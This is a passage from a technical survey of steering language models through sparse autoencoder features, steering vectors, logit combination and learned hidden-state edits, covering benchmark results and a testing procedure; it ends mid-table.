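Some researchers steer with SAE features differently, either by adding a multiple of the decoder direction to the hidden state or by leaving out the error. The units for steering strength also vary. Templeton and colleagues give strengths as multiples of the highest activation on the SAE's training data, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen use absolute values from 100 to 575 and pick the best one for each feature.

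### The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration

The best-known example of SAE steering dates from May 2024. One feature in the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to images of it. When Templeton and colleagues clamped this feature to ten times its highest observed activation, the model described itself as the bridge. They also clamped other features.

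| Feature | Clamped to (× highest activation) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | Model identified itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | Model mentioned a bridge when it otherwise would not |
| Addition in code | 5 | Model gave 3 as the output of code that multiplies 1 by 2 |
| Errors in code | 3 | Model invented an error message for correct code |
| Errors in code | −5 | Model ignored a bug and gave the output of the corrected code |

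Templeton and colleagues usually clamped features to values between −10 and 10. At about ±100, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated endlessly. Interesting effects generally required values outside the range seen on ordinary text. They suspect this is because a concept normally activates several related features, while clamping changes only one.

Anthropic also put a steered model online for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when a user asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The demonstration showed that a single feature can control what a large commercial model writes about. It did not measure how often steering works or whether the answers remained useful.

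Users who tried the same thing on small open models reported that low strengths had no visible effect, slightly higher ones produced repetitive gibberish, and the best strength varied from prompt to prompt. Values of five or ten times the highest activation, which had worked on Claude, were far too strong. Researchers have since looked more closely at which feature to steer.

### What a feature detects and what it produces

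Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the text that activates it most, and often have a language model write the label. To check the label "Golden Gate Bridge", Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well it fitted about 1,000 pieces of text on which the feature was active. The label fitted the text with the strongest activations very well. Text with weaker activations was often about other San Francisco landmarks or similar bridges. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that such labels give a false sense of security, because most of the text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge.

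The objection probably matters more for suppressing a feature than for strengthening it. Strengthening pushes the feature far beyond its usual range, and the label fits best at high activations. Clamping the feature to zero would mostly affect text that is not about the bridge.

Even an accurate label describes only what the encoder responds to, while steering uses the decoder direction. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested features related to social biases. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) cites it among the evidence that the text that activates a feature does not fully predict the feature's effect on the output.

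Arad and colleagues distinguish "input features", which mainly capture patterns in the input, from "output features", which mainly affect what the model writes. One of their examples is a feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model that responds to the word "primary". When they steered with it after the words "She saw a", moderate strengths had no clear effect, and a high strength made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the last word had been "primary". This makes sense for an early feature that identifies the current word, since later layers use that information to predict the next one. A feature in layer 22 whose direction favours the word "hair" worked much better. At a suitable strength, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess, though at too high a strength it wrote only "hair".

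### The output score

Arad and colleagues measure how well a feature promotes its own concept with an output score.

1. Normalise the feature's decoder direction, multiply it by the unembedding matrix, and list the 20 tokens with the highest results. These tokens stand for the concept.
2. Run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," while strongly amplifying the feature.
3. Find the listed token that ranks highest in the model's prediction. With rank $r$, probability $p$ and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, compute $\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$.
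4. Subtract the same quantity for the model without steering.

The rank makes little difference in practice. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, even a token ranked 1,000th has its probability multiplied by 0.996. The score is therefore roughly the increase in the probability of the most likely listed token. It was 0.808 for the "hair" feature and 0.000005 for the "primary" feature. Computing the score requires no labelled text. It takes only one run of the model per feature, because the quantity in the last step is close to zero for a neutral prompt.

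Their input score is the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that also appear on its list. In a random sample of 100 features per layer from two Gemma 2 models, features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored high on both, and those that did tended to produce words that often accompany the concept. For instance, steering with a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

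Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures, even though steering vectors usually work best there. This is probably because the output score captures only a feature's immediate effect on a few words. A feature for politeness might change the tone of a whole reply without making any of 20 listed tokens likely after "In my experience,". A low output score is a good reason to doubt a feature for a word or a narrow topic, but a weaker reason to reject one for a style.

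Arad and colleagues tested whether discarding features with low output scores improves steering. They counted how many listed tokens appeared in continuations of up to 20 tokens. The average rose from about 0.5–0.6 with all features to 1.1–1.4 with only those that scored at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Filtering also helped among features from later layers alone, so the benefit doesn't come only from selecting later layers. The test partly favours the method, though, because it counts the same tokens that the output score uses.

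AxBench, which uses an LLM judge, is a more independent test. On the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (an 86% gain) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (21%). Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain because they compare their filtered results with the lower scores in the original AxBench study, not with their own unfiltered run.

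Filtering also changes which concepts count toward the average, because each concept in this test has only one feature and discarding the feature discards the concept. The filtered average therefore shows how well the remaining features work, not how well SAEs can produce any concept a user asks for. A user who needs one of the discarded concepts has to find another method.

### Whether interpretable features steer better

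*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAEs with more easily understood features are better for steering. The researchers compared 90 SAEs of five designs and six levels of sparsity, trained on three language models. They measured interpretability by having an LLM judge describe each feature from examples and then try to predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering with AxBench scores for 100 features from each SAE.

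They compared every pair of SAEs to see whether the more interpretable one also steered better. The rank correlation was 0.298, where 1 would mean that it always did and 0 that there was no relation. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest (0.54) among the SAEs with the fewest active features, about 50 per token, and not statistically distinguishable from zero among those with 160 or more. Because each SAE counts as one data point, we can't infer much from this about whether a clearly labelled feature steers better than an obscure one in the same SAE.

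Wang and colleagues propose another way to choose features, measuring how much each one changes the model's confidence. They record the negative log probability of the most likely next token with and without the feature amplified, and look for large changes in either direction. If amplifying the feature raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the value falls from 0.69 to 0.11. This method needs no list of tokens, so it could also find features that work through unexpected words. The AxBench judge must still check whether the effect is related to the feature's label, because this method does not.

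| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The new measure improves on the output score by 41%, 37% and 13%. The paper's headline figure of 52.52% is the difference between the two methods' average percentage gains over no selection. Part of the advantage may come from the procedure, which tests several groups of features for each SAE and keeps the one that steers best. The highest score in the table, 0.399, is still low on a scale that goes up to 2.

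With features selected this way, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. A short steering test is therefore more informative than an interpretability score for choosing an SAE to steer with. The two kinds of evidence can also be used together. For example, Jørgensen and Hansen match features to tags that people have given to forum posts, then discard features with an output score below 0.001.

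### Split concepts and several features at once

Larger SAEs often divide a concept among several features, which researchers call feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest SAE, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Steering with one of the eleven may strengthen only one aspect of the concept, so it can make sense to steer with several together.

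One way to do this starts from contrasting texts. Let $\bar f_i^{\,+}$ and $\bar f_i^{\,-}$ be the average activations of feature $i$ on texts with and without the attribute. For a chosen set $S$ of features, the steering vector is

$$v = \sum_{i \in S} (\bar f_i^{\,+} - \bar f_i^{\,-})\, d_i.$$

If $S$ contained every feature, $v$ would be the difference in means between the two groups of reconstructed hidden states, since the decoder bias cancels. Choosing a smaller set leaves out parts of that difference. Unlike an ordinary mean difference, $v$ is made of separate features that the user can inspect. If the positive texts happened to be longer and one of the features responded to length, the user could see that feature and remove it.

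The usual way to choose $S$ is to rank features by a statistic, such as the difference in average activation, and keep the top $k$. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found that this method often misses better combinations. As they raised $k$ from 100 to 1,500, success rose at first, then levelled off or fell. They also built 32 sets by keeping the top 50 features and drawing another 50 at random from the next 100. Some of these sets steered better than the top 100.

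They attribute this to feature splitting, where two features may represent parts of the same concept but one ranks lower because it was less active in the sampled texts. Their method, NIFS, goes down the ranking and, for each feature it takes, adds the features from a larger pool whose decoder directions are most similar. The more an added feature's direction differs from that of the original feature, the more NIFS reduces its strength.

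The researchers added NIFS to four ways of ranking features and tested it on reducing toxicity, controlling sentiment and making a model favour one of two conflicting sources of knowledge. NIFS raised the success rate in nearly every case, but mostly by less than three percentage points. The largest gain, from 80.8% to 85.3%, was in reducing toxicity on Llama 2 7B. On Gemma 3 12B, the newest model they tested, eleven of twelve results improved and one fell slightly. A statistical measure of fluency hardly changed.

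Only some of the neighbours NIFS added seem related to the original feature. For a feature labelled as strong frustration or anger, it added one for profanity, which is plausible. For a feature about differing values in relationships, it added one for programming errors, yet the directions in this second pair were more similar than those in the first. Either similar directions do not always have similar meanings, or some of the labels are wrong. NIFS also depends on the initial ranking, because it cannot find useful neighbours for an irrelevant feature.

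One can also optimise all the features for each text instead of adding a fixed sum of them. In *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026) average the feature activations of example texts for each class, such as safe, short and long routes through a grid. They then change the features of a new text step by step, following the gradient that brings them closer to the average for the wanted class and further from the others. Moving the features directly to the wanted average made the outputs less varied. Their SAEs act on attention queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens an attention head retrieves information from. Changing the queries disturbed later hidden states much less than changing the residual stream at the same layer did.

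Steering with more features does not necessarily improve control. Users who steered a small Llama model with several features for the same landmark reported only a marginal benefit over one well-chosen feature. Others tried a commercial tool that selects a set of features from a short description of the desired behaviour. They found that it produced less of the behaviour than a plain instruction did, and less coherent text. Combining the tool with an instruction produced the behaviour most strongly, but the text remained less coherent.

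### What an SAE adds and what it can miss

The main advantage of an SAE over a mean difference is that it provides directions without anyone having to choose the concepts first. A user can search the labels or run a few example texts to see which features become active, and may find concepts that few people would have thought to collect contrasting texts for. For example, the feature for errors in code responds to misspelled variable names, division by zero and invalid inputs, and to similar bugs in Python, C and Scheme, but not to a spelling mistake in an English sentence.

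Templeton and colleagues compared feature steering with mean-difference vectors in seven cases, building each vector from only a few examples. The vectors worked about as well as the features in two cases and had no useful effect in the other five. But the comparison favored the features, because the researchers had picked cases in which feature steering worked, and a few examples are very little data for a mean difference. They acknowledge that with more data such vectors may do as well as features or better.

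An SAE can also lack a feature for the wanted concept. When asked, Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but even the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept gets a feature depends largely on how often it appears in the training text. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion working features, whereas their largest had about 12 million. The model may still represent such a concept, and the SAE may express it through a combination of broader features. For example, the features "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" could together represent New York City. There is then no single feature to clamp, but computing a mean difference requires only suitable texts.

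The set of features depends on the SAE as well as the language model. It changes with the size of the SAE, as the San Francisco example shows. Training also starts from random weights, so a second run on the same hidden states can produce different features. A feature's number, label and best strength therefore apply only to the SAE it came from, and anyone who replaces that SAE has to find and test the feature again.

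## How a change to hidden states reaches the next-token scores

A steering vector and a clamped feature both add a direction to the hidden state. This can change the model's next word only if it changes the logits. A steering vector added at the very end of the network amounts to a fixed bonus or penalty for each token. When a direction is added earlier, later layers process the changed state, so the effect varies with the text.

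### At the end of the network

Let $h$ be the final hidden state after normalisation, and let $w_i$ be the unembedding matrix's vector for token $i$, so that the token's logit is $z_i = w_i \cdot h$. Adding $\alpha v$ to the hidden state gives

$$w_i \cdot (h + \alpha v) = z_i + \alpha\, w_i \cdot v.$$

The vector of token scores changes by $\alpha W v$, where $W$ has one row $w_i$ per token. This change does not depend on the hidden state, so a given token's score changes by the same amount at every step, regardless of the text.

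Suppose the final hidden state is (1, 0), the steering vector is (0, 1) and the strength is 1.

| Token | $w_i$ | Logit | Probability | Steered logit | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.21 | 2 | 0.47 |
| bad | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.06 |
| the | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.58 | 2 | 0.47 |

A table that adds 1 to the logit of "good" and subtracts 1 from that of "bad" would have the same effect. Any vector added at this point corresponds to such a table, but most tables do not correspond to a vector, because in GPT-2-XL a vector has only 1,600 numbers and a table needs about 50,000. The added vector gives similar bonuses to tokens whose own vectors are similar, which may help with words missing from the example texts.

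In practice, programs usually add the vector before the final normalisation, so the bonus is no longer constant. Suppose the normalisation scales every state to length 1. The state (1, 0) becomes (1, 1) after steering and about (0.71, 0.71) after normalisation, which gives "good" a probability of 0.45. The state (3, 0) has the same unsteered probabilities, but steering raises "good" only to 0.29. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) shows that, for small changes, only the part of the added vector at right angles to the hidden state has an effect, and that this effect is inversely proportional to the hidden state's length. Other layers also normalise their input, which probably explains why the best steering strengths in Gurgurov and colleagues' tests were a similar fraction of the hidden state's length in every model family.

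A last-layer vector can act much like a fixed bonus added to token scores. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors, one layer at a time, to improve a model's answers to maths problems. The last-layer vector for Qwen2.5-Math-7B closed more than half the gap between the original model and a fully trained one. Multiplying it by the unembedding matrix gives the largest score increase to the token "To". The vector mainly affected the first word of the answer, because a bonus changes little where a token is very unlikely. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised accuracy by 10–11 points, about three quarters of the vector's improvement.

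### At an earlier layer

If the program adds the vector at an earlier layer, every later layer computes from the changed state. For a small change, we can approximate the combined effect of these layers by a matrix $J$, the Jacobian, which gives the change in the final hidden state for each small change at the steered layer. The logits then change by about

$$\Delta z \approx \alpha\, W J v.$$

*CoRect* (2026), a study of conflicts between a prompt and a model's stored knowledge, derives this formula for one token with the chain rule. The difference from the last-layer case is that $J$ depends on the text so far. Attention also carries the change to later positions. If the program adds the vector at several positions $s$, the change in the logits at position $t$ is about

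$$\Delta z_t \approx \alpha\, W \sum_{s \le t} J_{t,s}\, v,$$

where $J_{t,s}$ describes how a change at position $s$ affects the final state at position $t$.

To extend the example, suppose a later layer multiplies the second coordinate by a number $g$ that it computes from the context. After "The film was", where an opinion is likely to follow, $g$ is 1. After "The film is about", it is 0. For simplicity, suppose the unsteered state is (1, 0) in both cases. Then

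$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & g \end{pmatrix}.$$

After "The film was", the vector raises the probability of "good" from 0.21 to 0.47, as before. After "The film is about", the later layer removes the vector, and the probabilities stay at 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. A fixed table of bonuses could not produce both results, because it would raise the probability of "good" in both contexts.

The formula holds only for small changes. According to *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), the terms it leaves out grow with the square of the change. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) tested a similar approximation by making small random changes to the weights of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. When the model's most likely token changed, the approximation gave the same new token in 89.7% of cases. Steering often involves larger changes, so the formula is more useful for understanding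 why context matters than for predicting the output when steering is strong.

Sinii and colleagues measured how much the effect varies between tokens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They added a vector at one layer, recorded how each token's hidden state changed at later layers, and compared each change with the average one. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. If $J$ were the same for every token, the similarity would always be 1. It was at least 0.8 one layer later, then declined but stayed above 0.3, and rose again near the last layer. The later layers therefore made the vector's effect vary considerably between tokens, but did not erase its overall direction.

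Sinii and colleagues also tested what a single remaining layer contributes. A vector trained for the second-to-last layer improved accuracy more than the last-layer vector did. Most of this advantage disappeared when they added the second-to-last-layer vector after the last layer instead. When they added it inside the last layer, after the attention block, it kept more than half of its total gain, so much of the effect came from the feed-forward block. This vector favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution", and symbols that begin a line of code.

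Later layers do not always make the effect more appropriate. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 behaviours on Llama 2 7B Chat. Some responded to steering much less reliably than others, and steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. This would be expected if some behaviours lack a single direction that works in every context.

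### Where the dependence on context comes from

In most forms of logit combination, the adjustment also depends on the context, unlike SWAI's fixed table. In DExperts, for example, an effective pair of small models would raise the score of "good" after "The film was" and leave it unchanged after "The film is about".

With activation steering, the model's later layers therefore determine how the change affects the scores in each context. These layers usually represent the text better than a small expert does, but unless the vector was trained for its effect on the output, no training has ensured that they respond to it sensibly. When next-token scores are combined, the adjustment instead comes from an expert or classifier that has learned from examples which words express the attribute in which contexts, though it may be too small or too narrowly trained to do this well.

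Logit combination can exactly reproduce the next-token probabilities of any steered model. One can run the model with and without the steering vector and add the difference in logits (steered minus unsteered) to the unsteered logits, although this would be pointless in practice. Reproducing a logit combination by steering is harder, because the change to the hidden state has to produce the right logits in every context.

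### LM-Steer

LM-Steer, which Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, introduced, belongs to both families. It changes the vector $w_i$ of every token to $w_i + \varepsilon A w_i$, where $A$ is a learned matrix and $\varepsilon$ is the steering strength. The logits become

$$h \cdot w_i + \varepsilon\, h^{\top} A\, w_i.$$

The second term is a bonus for each token. It contains $h$, so it changes with the text, unlike the bonus from a constant vector. Replacing the final hidden state $h$ by $h + \varepsilon A^{\top} h$ and leaving the tokens' vectors unchanged gives the same scores. Han and colleagues' program uses this method because it is faster.

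The matrix lets the bonus depend on the hidden state. For example, let $A$ have a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere, and let $\varepsilon = 1$. The bonus is then the first coordinate of $h$ times the second coordinate of $w_i$. For the state (1, 0), "good" gains 1 and "bad" loses 1, as with the steering vector. For the state (0, 1), neither score changes, whereas a constant vector would give "good" the same bonus in both states.

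Han and colleagues give another case, in which a model always writes "AB" but should write "AB" and "BA" equally often. It would have to choose either letter first and then the other, and no fixed bonus for A or B can make it do this. They also prove that LM-Steer can turn any distribution over texts of limited length into any other. But in the proof they choose the hidden states and token vectors freely, with a separate dimension for each possible fragment of text. In a real model these are already fixed, and the bonus can depend on the hidden state only linearly.

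To reduce toxicity, Han and colleagues trained $A$ to make harmless comments more likely at strength $\varepsilon$ and toxic ones more likely at $-\varepsilon$. For GPT-2 Large, this meant training 1.6 million numbers, about 0.2% of the model's size. They used the same test that Liu and colleagues used for DExperts. In the table, "worst toxicity" is the score of the most toxic of each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts.

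| Method | Worst toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 |
| Constant offset | 0.270 | 15.4% | 18.3 |
| LM-Steer | 0.249 | 8.9% | 28.3 |

The constant offset, which gives each token its own learned bonus regardless of context, did surprisingly well. Much of what Perspective scores as toxic consists of particular words, which a model can avoid without using the context. The offset's low perplexity is less impressive than it looks because the text it produced was also less varied.

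LM-Steer's lead over DExperts is less certain. The scores for GPT-2, GeDi and DExperts match those Liu and colleagues published in 2021. If Han and colleagues copied them, the methods were scored with different versions of Perspective, which may have favoured LM-Steer. In a small comparison, four student raters judged LM-Steer's text less toxic than DExperts' in 24% of cases, more toxic in 19.5% and equally toxic in the rest.

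Context mattered more for sentiment. On prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, the constant offset produced positive text 26% of the time, DExperts 36% and LM-Steer 41%. The offset's perplexity was 99, compared with 46 and 41 for the others. DExperts worked best for steering from positive to negative. It left 36% of continuations positive, compared with 55% for LM-Steer and 74% for the offset. These are all small base models from the GPT-2 era, so the results are mainly useful for showing when a constant offset is not enough.

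### Steering as a change of prior belief

Logit combination follows from Bayes' rule, and Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give a Bayesian account of steering too. They treat the model as if it held a degree of belief in a concept $c$, such as a particular personality, as opposed to its absence $\bar c$. Examples in the prompt provide evidence for the concept, while steering changes the prior odds, meaning the odds before any evidence. With $N$ examples and steering strength $m$,

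$$\log \frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(\bar c \mid x)} = b + k N^{1-\delta} + a m.$$

Here $b$ is the log prior odds without steering, and $\delta$ makes each further example count for less. The term $am$ comes from the linear representation hypothesis. If a linear probe can read the log odds from the hidden state, adding a given multiple of a fixed vector to that state changes the log odds by the same amount for every text.

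The equation implies that steering can replace examples. Suppose $b = -4$, $k = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$. Without steering, the concept becomes more likely than not after 16 examples, since $\sqrt{16} = 4$. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, this happens after four examples.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas, including a narcissist and a moral nihilist. They gave the model up to 128 examples of a persona's answers, asked whether it would say a given statement, and measured the probability of the answer that matched the persona. The equation's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the model's actual probabilities ($r = 0.98$). It also predicted how many examples the model would need before the matching answer became the more likely one ($r = 0.97$).

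In this test, the parallel with logit combination is close because the answer is "Yes" or "No" and one of the two matches the persona. Shifting the log odds of the persona is therefore the same as shifting the difference between two logits. For ordinary text, the two shifts differ. Suppose the model's predictions are an even mixture of two writers, one positive and one negative. The positive writer uses "good", "bad" and "the" with probabilities 0.40, 0.02 and 0.58, and the negative writer uses them with probabilities 0.02, 0.40 and 0.58. The mixture gives the probabilities from the first example.

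| Change | good | bad | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Log prior odds of the positive writer raised by 2 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Positive writer certain | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Bayes' rule for logit combination, weight 1 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Bayes' rule for logit combination, weight 2 | 0.57 | 0.001 | 0.43 |
| Last-layer vector, strength 1 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Last-layer vector, strength 3 | 0.88 | 0.002 | 0.12 |

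Changing the prior can at most produce the positive writer's own distribution, which Bayes' rule gives at a weight of 1. It never makes neutral words such as "the" less likely and never produces broken text. A higher weight or a strong steering vector goes beyond that distribution and also takes probability from neutral words.

Steering vectors make the text incoherent at high strengths, so the account can hold only over a limited range. Bigelow and colleagues found the predicted pattern at strengths between about −3 and 3 for some personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for others. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect. Bigelow's group fitted the equation to averages over many questions, so although it describes average behaviour well, it doesn't show that the model responds in the same way to each text. Tan and colleagues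 found that some vectors had the opposite of the intended effect on individual inputs, which could not happen if steering changed the log odds equally for every text.

### Training a hidden-state edit to reproduce guidance

A hidden-state edit can match logit combination only if it produces the right logits in many contexts. Heyman and Vandeputte found that a prompt's effect on the hidden states varies from token to token, so a constant vector is unlikely to do this.

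In October 2026, *DIAL* introduced a method of the same name that trains a more flexible edit to reproduce classifier-free guidance, which combines the model's predictions with and without an instruction. A guidance level $\gamma$ of 1 is ordinary prompting, and lower values weaken the instruction's effect.

Training needs only requests and instructions, without example responses or a judge.

1. Choose a level between 0.5 and 2 at random.
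2. Let the steered model write a response. It sees only the request, while a small added network, the adapter, receives the instruction and the level.
3. At every token of that response, compute the distribution that guidance would give.
4. Adjust the adapter to bring the steered distribution closer to it. The language model's weights stay fixed.

The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the guided distribution $P$ and the steered distribution $Q$, averaged over the tokens of the response:

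$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q).$$

Here $\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M)$ is the average of $\log(P/M)$ over tokens drawn from $P$. The loss is zero when the two distributions are identical. A small extra penalty discourages large edits.

The adapter acts at one layer. For each token, it looks at the current hidden state, the instruction and the 16 most recent states, and from these computes a direction $u$ of length 1, a threshold $\tau$ and a weight $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The edit has two steps:

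$$h^P = h + \max(0,\ \tau - u \cdot h)\, u, \qquad h' = \left[\rho + (1-\rho)\frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert h^P \rVert}\right] h^P.$$

The first step moves the state along $u$ just far enough to reach the threshold, and leaves it alone if it is already there. The second step determines how much of the resulting change in length to keep. Suppose the state is (3, 0), the direction is (0, 1) and the threshold is 4. The first step gives (3, 4), which has length 5. With $\rho = 1$ the state stays there, and with $\rho = 0$ it shrinks to (1.8, 2.4), which has the original length, 3. The threshold and the weight depend on the level, so raising the level can have a different effect from multiplying the edit by a larger number.

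The next table compares DIAL with the guidance it imitates on Gemma 2 9B, for 100 concepts absent from its training. Scores are on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2 and use the median of three LLM judges.

| Level | Concept: guidance | Concept: DIAL | Overall: guidance | Overall: DIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.93 | 1.16 | 0.96 |
| 1.5 | 1.46 | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
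| 2 | 1.58 | 1.42 | 1.32 | 1.24 |

DIAL's concept score rises steadily with the level, and from level 1 upwards it is 82–90% of guidance's score. When the prompt described the level with a number or with words such as "very slightly", the concept score differed by at most 0.21 between the lowest and highest settings.

The comparison with other methods uses a single judge, GPT-4o-mini, so its scores are lower. Some come from earlier papers.

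| Method | AxBench's 500 concepts | 100 held-out concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.049 | 1.060 |
| Guidance, level 2 | – | 1.115 |
| DIAL, level 2 | 1.059 | 1.036 |
| Prompting and DIAL, level 1 | 1.198 | 1.218 |
| HyperSteer | 1.091 | – |
| FLAS | 0.997 | 0.987 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte, one layer | 0.900 | – |
| RePS | 0.892 | – |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.191 | – |

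DIAL does about as well as prompting, and combining the two works better than either alone. FLAS scored higher in Jin and colleagues' own test, which used different requests and responses twice as long. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, DIAL scored below FLAS by 0.185 and 0.112 on the two sets, probably because this model follows prompts poorly, so guidance gives DIAL a weaker example to learn from. DIAL also runs faster than guidance, which has to run the model twice for every token. DIAL kept 96–99% of the unsteered model's throughput, compared with 41–86% for guidance.

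Combining the edit with prompting also tests whether the edit acts like guidance. If the edit adds $\gamma$ times the difference between the prompted and unprompted logits, applying it to a model that already has the prompt should give guidance at level $1 + \gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.5$, 1 and 1.5, the combination had concept scores of 1.35, 1.58 and 1.67, compared with 1.46, 1.58 and 1.64 for guidance at levels 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The combination matched guidance well for concepts, but stayed below it for personas.

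DIAL did much worse on exact instructions. The study trained a second version on 98,625 varied instructions and tested it on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a format. On Gemma 2 9B, 9.6% of responses met the requirements without an instruction, 72.8% with a prompt, and 78.0% with guidance at its best level. DIAL without the prompt reached 53.8%. Across six models, its best result was 22 to 30 points below guidance's.

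The study suggests that an edit at one layer has too little capacity, since guidance lets every layer process the instruction. That is plausible, although editing four layers of Gemma 2 2B instead of one raised the AxBench score by only 0.057. When the instruction was also in the prompt, DIAL came within two points of guidance on five of the six models. A hidden-state edit can therefore reproduce most of guidance's effect for topics and strengthen an instruction already in the prompt, but it cannot yet replace the instruction when the details matter.

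## Testing whether an intervention changed the attribute

Adding almost any large vector to a model's hidden states, or large numbers to its logits, will change what it writes. To claim control over an attribute, a researcher has to show that the attribute itself changed, that the chosen direction or scores caused the change, and that the text is still usable.

### A test procedure

Each of these steps catches a different mistake.

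1. Set aside test prompts before building the vector, table or classifier, and use other prompts to choose the layer and strength. This catches methods that work only on the examples used to tune them. Near-copies have to stay on the same side of the split. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, kept all items about the same behaviour in the same setting together, such as those about cooking on a boat.
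2. Run the unsteered model on the same prompts with the same sampling settings. This catches attributes that the model would have produced anyway, and faults that leave the intervention switched off. If the claim is that steering is useful, also run the model with a plain request for the attribute.
3. Repeat the test with several random vectors of the same length or, for logit combination, with the scores shuffled among the tokens, as An and colleagues did for SWAI. This catches effects that any disturbance of that size would have.
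4. Sweep the strength, including zero and negative values. This catches results that depend on one lucky setting. Braun fits a line through the average effects at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and uses its slope as the score. When comparing two methods, choose strengths at which their texts are equally good, or the more destructive method may win.
5. Grade the attribute separately from fluency and relevance to the prompt. This catches text that is full of the attribute but useless, which perplexity can miss. The grader should not know which texts come from the steered model, and should not be a classifier that helped to build the method.
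6. Have people grade a sample of the texts under the same conditions. This catches a judge that rewards the wrong thing, such as isolated words associated with the concept.
7. Report the effect on each prompt as well as the average. This catches methods that backfire on some prompts. If steering raises the log odds of the intended answer by 2 on 70% of prompts and lowers them by 1 on the rest, the average is still a healthy-looking 1.1.

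The random vectors in step 3 can be a weak control, because most directions hardly affect the output. Gao and colleagues tested random vectors drawn from the few directions that most affected the model's choice of answer letter. These vectors changed the answer probabilities almost as much as the steering vector's component in those directions did, but not consistently toward the target. Random vectors outside those directions had almost no effect. A convincing control should change the output about as much as the steering vector does.

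### Meaning or answer letters

A steering vector built from multiple-choice questions may improve a model's score on such questions just by making it favour a particular letter. In August 2026, Gao and colleagues published a test for this that keeps the vector fixed and changes what the letters stand for.

Their main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviours in context as taboo, normal or expected. Cooking on a boat, for instance, is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. They built vectors with contrastive activation addition, Panickssery and colleagues' averaging method, using questions in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. A vector from "taboo" to "expected" therefore raised C relative to A. They then asked the same questions with A as expected, B as taboo and C as normal. If the vector encodes the meaning, it should raise A relative to B, but if it encodes the letters,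 it will still raise C relative to A.

Gao and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They added the vector once, just before the answer, about three quarters of the way through the layers, and subtracted the average effect of five random vectors of the same length. The numbers below are the increases in the log of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities due to steering, averaged over the models and three pairs of labels.

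| Meaning of A / B / C | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
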